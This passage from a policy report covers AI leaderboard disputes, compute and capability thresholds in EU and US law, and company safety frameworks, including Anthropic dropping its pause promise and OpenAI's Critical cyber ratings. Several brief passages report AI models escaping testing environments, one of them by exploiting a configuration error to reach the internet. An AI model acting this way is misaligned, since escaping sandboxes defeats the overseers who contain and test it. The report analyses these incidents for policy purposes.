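The two sides also disagreed about the size of the benefit. The paper's simulations showed a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in.

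LMArena's figure is more believable as an estimate of the effect of luck alone, because luck in the earlier votes does not carry over to new ones. But versions can also differ in real ways, and a developer that picks the version voters like best keeps that advantage. LMArena considers this a useful service because it helps developers find their best model. Critics worry that developers will find the model that best suits Arena's voters, who may not want what other users want.

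An experiment by Singh and colleagues supports the critics. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore does not establish that the model would have climbed the Arena ranking by as much, but it suggests that training on Arena data can improve performance on Arena-style questions much more than general performance. Large developers also had more of this data. OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth, while 83 models with downloadable weights together accounted for 29.7%.

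Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers disclose in the paper that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the operators need developers to keep submitting models.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. The table compares the paper's five recommendations with Arena's rules as of 30 April, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

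| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Arena gives private results only to the developer |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No stated limit beyond Arena's capacity |
| Retire the same share of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Show models to voters at fair rates | Usually equal rates, but more for new and leading models, with a statistical correction |
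| List the models that Arena has retired | Adopted |

Arena tightened its rules in other ways. From May 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) made a model's score provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. The 2026 rules mark the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that offers a model on Arena before its general release must also confirm in writing that the public will get the same model.

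These changes address lucky scores and mismatched models. Developers can still search for the version that voters prefer, and the changes don't reduce the ranking's influence.

### What a headline score leaves out

A model's score depends partly on the software that runs the model during the test. A Hacker News commenter said that ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that tests reasoning, allows models no extra software. Suppose model A scores 60% on a test in a standard setup like that and 90% with a program written to suit it, while model B scores 70% in the standard setup. A is 10 points behind B when both use the standard setup, but a reader who saw only the 90% and the 70% would probably conclude that A was better.

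The adapted result would still be useful. Customers normally run a model inside software that stores notes and manages what the model sees, so a score obtained without that software can understate the performance they would get. Another commenter argued for testing models on ARC-AGI-3 with a small program of this kind. An adapted setup may predict what a customer can do with a model better than the standard setup, which is better for comparing models.

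Settings can change other scores too. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the software around its SWE-bench Verified test, and the same models scored significantly higher. Some developers had left out tasks that would not run on their systems, so GPT-5's published result covered 477 tasks instead of 500. Epoch AI notes that testers often do not report the settings they used, which makes it hard to explain why two published scores differ.

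Sometimes it is unclear which model earned a score. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a test of long tasks in which Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and an older Anthropic model took over partway through. The testers reported results both with and without the tasks the older model had worked on.

A single score is also a poor measure of reliability, which matters most when a job has many steps or someone repeats it often. If a model has an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt at a task, it will succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time (0.9^5). Most benchmarks that use several attempts average them, which would give this model 90%. Artificial Analysis has one test that requires five successes out of five, but it doesn't count towards the main index.

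### The case for leaderboards

Without shared scores, most buyers would have to rely on advertising, other people's impressions or their own tests. A Hacker News user trying to judge a new Chinese model found some posts calling it useless and others calling it amazing, and did not want to spend a week testing it. A small company choosing among a dozen models has a harder task. Even a flawed ranking can narrow the dozen to three or four worth trying.

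Outside testers also provide a check on developers, who choose which results to put in their launch tables. Artificial Analysis runs every model under the same conditions, and once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer must let it finish. These practices make it harder for developers to publish only favorable results, though developers can still train for the tests.

Publishing a benchmark's tasks and data helps outsiders examine the benchmark as well as the models. The LessWrong audit was possible because anyone could read Pro's public tasks, and Singh and colleagues relied heavily on data that Arena had released. But public tasks also end up in training data. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately, which should reduce this exposure but would make faults like those in Pro much harder for outsiders to find. A benchmark's maker could get some of each benefit by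 keeping the questions secret while the test is in use and publishing them all when it is retired.

### Which lessons carry over

The journal impact factor is the closest parallel to SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI, like critics of the impact factor, could only ask others to stop using the metric. The Federal Reserve's experience is much less relevant, since its committee could demote the money supply by itself.

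The University of California could hide SAT scores from the people who read applications, whereas the maker of an AI benchmark usually hides the questions from the models. Hiding the questions keeps the scores accurate for longer, but buyers can still give them too much weight. The questions are also hard to keep secret, because a tester who uses a company's model over the internet has to send them to the company.

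The experience of Scottish doctors suggests that performance can fall when a score no longer affects pay. That risk seems smaller for coding tests. A model can still fix bugs after its developer stops publishing a score, and customers will soon complain if the next model writes bad code. The risk is greater for qualities customers can't easily see, such as how often a model invents facts in a field they don't know.

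AI benchmarks also stop being useful sooner than most of the metrics that other institutions have demoted. England's four-hour target has lasted more than 20 years, while Pro went from recommended replacement to retraction in less than five months. Even without cheating, a pass-or-fail test stops distinguishing the best models once they all pass nearly everything. Anyone who compares AI models therefore has to expect each test to be temporary, and has less time to design a successor than a government, which can spend years replacing a target.

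Part of the British research on doctors would be easy to copy because OpenAI has stopped reporting Verified scores and Anthropic has not, which creates a small natural experiment. Epoch AI could run both companies' new models on Verified and on a fresh test of similar skills. If OpenAI had been training for Verified and then stopped, its models should do worse relative to Anthropic's on Verified but not on the fresh test. With only two companies, the result would be suggestive at best, and OpenAI's models may still learn the answers by accident from public code.

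## Thresholds in AI regulation and company safety policies

Unlike buyers, who can ignore a leaderboard, AI developers cannot ignore a number that triggers legal duties. In AI regulation, that number is usually the amount of computation used to train a model. Companies' own safety policies rely more on tests of dangerous skills, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software.

Many of these thresholds only trigger scrutiny. A developer above the threshold has to test the model, describe its risks and report accidents, and may then release it. Stricter thresholds determine whether the developer may continue training the model or release it at all. Lawmakers have so far preferred thresholds that trigger scrutiny, and most promises to halt training or release have come from the companies themselves.

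### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total arithmetic that a developer's chips do to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

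Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Chip records provide a second estimate. Meta reported about 30.8 million hours of chip time, on chips that can do at most about 989 trillion operations a second. If they averaged 40% of that speed, the total was about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The two estimates differ by about a sixth, which would matter only for a model very close to a threshold. Llama 3.1 is well above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and well below the American threshold of 10^26.

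### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but they do not need a licence to release them. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

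The provider can rebut the presumption. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of official guidance, says the provider bears the burden of proof and may have to notify the European Commission before training is complete. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the provider's argument must concern what the model can do. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that is no better than rivals trained with a tenth as much. It could submit test results showing this, and the Commission would decide whether to accept them.

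The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The criteria include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and how many businesses and people use the model.

The law also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original figure of 10^25.

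Developers often build on someone else's model, so the Commission's guidelines also cover modifications. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company modifying a model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate that figure for a systemic-risk model, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold for such models, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

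### American thresholds

The United States had a federal compute threshold for about 15 months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*).

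Two states have since adopted the 10^26 threshold. California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training and any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely. The bill that New York's legislature first passed would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this ban and relied on scrutiny instead.

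| Rule | Compute threshold | Main duties above it | Can the developer rebut it? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents | Yes | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish reports on new models and report incidents; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | No | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties for large developers | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
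| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | Report to the federal government | No | Revoked |

Companies' own safety policies came before much of this legislation. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes them as a foundation for the European, Californian and New York laws. Some companies now keep separate documents for legal compliance and for their own safety policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal compliance and uses the legal compute thresholds, while its older safety policy does not depend on those thresholds.

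### Is compute the right number?

Compute is an input to a model, and the capability that a given amount of it produces keeps changing. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A level that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 would take 10^25 in 2026 and 5 × 10^24 in 2027, when an equally capable model would no longer trigger the European presumption. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would let more developers exceed the threshold with models that are no longer exceptionally capable.

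Training compute also leaves out much of what can improve a model after training. A finished model can do better with more time per question or better software for using tools. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore treats any one-time test as a lower bound on a model's abilities. It also notes that advances in reasoning can produce new capabilities with less training than before.

Developers might also split the work to stay below a compute threshold. The European and Californian rules make this harder by adding up the compute from successive stages. But under the EU's one-third rule, a company could add 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP to another developer's model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP without taking on a provider's duties, even though the addition alone nearly reaches the threshold. The rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still examine such a case more closely.

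Compute has practical advantages over tests of ability. A developer has to reserve chips months ahead, so it knows before training begins roughly how much compute a model will use. An inspector can check the figure against chip records and electricity bills. Honest experts will rarely disagree about it by much, whereas test results can be unreliable. Engineers found about a third of the tasks in one leading coding benchmark to be broken.

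These advantages make compute a reasonable way to decide which developers to examine, but the case against it is much stronger when it determines what they may do. If a harmless model exceeds a threshold that triggers review, the developer loses some time and money on tests and paperwork. If the same threshold barred release, the developer would lose the product, and a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay below the threshold could still be released.

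### How a company threshold works

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A framework typically names a dangerous capability and the safeguards the company will need once a model has it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists commitments to halt development as a recurring feature of these policies.

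OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. One way a model can reach Critical in the third area is by letting OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months.

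At OpenAI, people review a model's test scores before the company decides on safeguards. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, and a score that reaches one is a sign that the model may have a dangerous capability. Staff send the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which may ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies. The group then applies "holistic judgment" to all of the evidence and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those leaders.

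The test scores were therefore already advisory in 2025. But if the company concluded that a model was Critical, its framework required it to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. A company can weaken such a policy by giving officials more freedom in interpreting the tests or by removing the required response to their conclusion.

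OpenAI had also kept some discretion over the safeguards that crossing a threshold would trigger. If a rival released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own. It would have to rigorously confirm the rival's release, judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

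### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, each of which paired a level of capability with the protections it required. The original policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

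Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February. According to Firstpost, the company confirmed that it would no longer keep its commitment to pause training or delay release, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive said it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

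The new version relies more on disclosure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a published safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. It also separates what Anthropic recommends for the industry from what the company will do on its own, and has an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

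In this report's terms, Anthropic mainly removed the consequence. It still tests its models and must explain the results, but no result requires it to stop. The closest parallel is Scotland's decision to stop paying family doctors for their scores while still collecting the data. Much of the recorded care then disappeared. This is only weak evidence that the same would happen at Anthropic, because the doctors lost income, whereas Anthropic only freed itself from a restriction.

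The argument from competition has some merit. If one company pauses while three others continue, almost the same models arrive slightly later, and the most cautious company has less influence over them. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023. A promise to pause constrains a company only when pausing would hurt its business, so a company that drops the promise because of competition drops it when it would have mattered most.

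According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some decided that no AI company's safety commitments were worth much. The Wall Street Journal reported that competitive pressure had led Anthropic to scale back its commitments, which Mowshowitz considered oversimplified but not wrong. Many critics expected the company to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans. They also asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

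Neither side has shown whether the change altered what Anthropic did. An outside reviewer could apply the last version of the old policy to each model released since February and check whether Anthropic would have had to pause. The result would depend on how much test evidence the risk reports contain and on how the reviewer interpreted the old levels, some of which required a lot of judgement.

### OpenAI reaches its own threshold

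On 7 August 2026, OpenAI applied its highest threshold when it determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. The company had also put its largest planned training run on hold. Work on Astra could continue only under the company's strictest security controls, and many tasks remained paused until they met those controls.

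The threshold was only one reason OpenAI paused. In July, OpenAI had a security incident involving Hugging Face, which showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable models. OpenAI cited both the incident and the preliminary findings about Astra as reasons for slowing down, so it is impossible to tell how long the threshold alone would have made it pause.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, the first to do so. By November, two public models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, had Critical ratings in cybersecurity. The highest rating brought delay and stricter security but did not keep a model off the market. This is consistent with the 2025 framework, which required a halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards and let OpenAI judge what was adequate.

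By then, OpenAI had decided that the framework, written largely in 2023, was out of date for models that could hack by themselves, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large training run of the kind OpenAI had paused.

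Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must justify continuing and should stop if the evidence is weak. A capability threshold instead lets the developer continue until a test indicates danger, even if the test is weak. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

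OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's current release process. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It did so because monitors had caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to reach the internet, not because of a test score.

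OpenAI's test was already advisory, so the company did not demote it. OpenAI kept the possibility of a halt and added more points at which one could happen. On paper, this policy is stricter than Anthropic's February change. Its weakness is that OpenAI still reviews itself, and a company with a product ready to launch may be persuaded by an incomplete safety case.

OpenAI faces some outside checks. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including METR, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. California sued OpenAI the same month over at least 80 incidents in which AI agents had escaped their testing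 environments, and asked a court to order safeguards.

On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reported that the company wanted rival developers to adopt common thresholds, which would answer the complaint that one company cannot pause alone. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests, but its proposal does not set a value. Perplexity takes little computation and is easy to compare if everyone uses the same text. But further training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so perplexity could miss the abilities that worry regulators most.

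### A federal threshold that nobody outside can read

Trump's administration returned to pre-release checks in June 2026, using a secret test instead of a compute threshold. Reddy writes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that Executive Order 14409 told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber skills. Agencies would also design a framework that let developers ask whether an unreleased model was a "covered frontier model". Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) explains in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the benchmark sets the threshold for that label.

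The order asks developers to give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, according to Mondaq. It says it does not authorise any mandatory licence. Just Security notes that the order cites no statute that would allow one, and expects courts would quickly block an attempt to impose it.

Officials soon influenced releases anyway. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the government relied on verbal evidence and that no expert-led evaluation had been reported. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organisations. OpenAI said that this should not become "the long-term default", according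 to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Both interventions came before the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August. The administration then declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, also described the result as a licensing system in practice. Outsiders still did not know which models the system covered, who could see the framework, or whether a participating developer could share its models with other governments.

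A secret benchmark has the advantage that developers cannot train for its questions. Officials who can act without a score can also respond to a danger that no benchmark covers. But developers cannot plan a release around a threshold they do not know, and outsiders cannot check whether two companies with equally capable models were treated the same. NIH's critics had a similar worry about hidden review scores.

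The 2023 order required developers above a published threshold only to report information. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* describes the 2026 order as broader in reach, although formally voluntary, so removing a threshold from the rules did not leave developers freer in this case.

### Three designs

Legislators and companies can combine a threshold with judgement in three ways. A fixed threshold applies to every model above it. A rebuttable presumption lets the developer argue that its model should be exempt. A one-way threshold sets a minimum that judgement may tighten but not loosen, as in the Basel rules when a bank thinks a borrower is riskier than its rating indicates.

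The table applies each design, with a line at 10^25 FLOP, to three invented models. "Covered" means that the extra duties apply.

| Model | Fixed threshold | Presumption | One-way threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak: 2 × 10^25 FLOP, weak on dangerous tasks | Covered | Not covered if the rebuttal succeeds | Covered |
| Elm: 2 × 10^25 FLOP, strong on dangerous tasks | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Yew: 6 × 10^24 FLOP, strong on dangerous tasks | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the judge acts |

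The EU combines two of the designs. Oak's provider can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate Yew. All three models fall below California's threshold of 10^26 operations, so its law would not cover them.

AI regulators have too short a record to show how the designs work under commercial pressure, so the predictions below are inferences from hospitals, banks and insurers.

With a fixed threshold, nobody has to judge each model individually, and anyone with the chip records can check whether a model crosses the line. Companies under commercial pressure try to stay just below the line or persuade legislators to raise it. English hospitals hurried out many patients in the last minutes before the four-hour limit, and some developers may similarly stop training just short of 10^25 FLOP. Researchers could look for a cluster of models just below that threshold. The companies with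 the most capable models are less likely to stop there, because they need far more compute to compete.

Under a presumption, the regulator decides whether a developer's rebuttal succeeds, but the developer supplies most of the evidence and knows the model better. Bank supervisors have the same disadvantage when a bank argues that a bond is safe. The AI regulator's task is somewhat easier, since a bank may hold thousands of bonds and few companies train models above 10^25 FLOP. A regulator with a small expert staff could examine every rebuttal thoroughly. Outsiders can check the decision only if the regulator publishes the developer's argument, and the regulator should probably publish its own reasons each time as well.

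A one-way threshold protects best against a developer that wants to argue its way out of a duty. Anyone can check that the minimum applied, but it is much harder to tell whether the judge should have gone beyond it. If the developer is the judge, it has a reason to avoid tests that might reveal a problem, as a bank does under the Basel rules. Developers do sometimes choose stricter protections themselves, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Still, outside assessors or a government testing body would have less reason to avoid finding problems.

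The European combination seems the most sensible way to decide whom to examine, because it can correct both kinds of mistake. A threshold for halting training is better as a one-way rule with an outside judge, since the pressure to continue will be greatest when a developer has already spent a lot on the model. Such a rule would sometimes stop a harmless model. OpenAI's framework does not fit this design, because its leaders make the final decision and may lower safeguards after a rival's release.

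Who can rewrite a threshold matters as much as how it is designed. A company can replace its own policy whenever it likes, as Anthropic did. California's law limits this a little. A large developer must follow its published safety framework and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and its reasons, but it may still remove a promise to pause.
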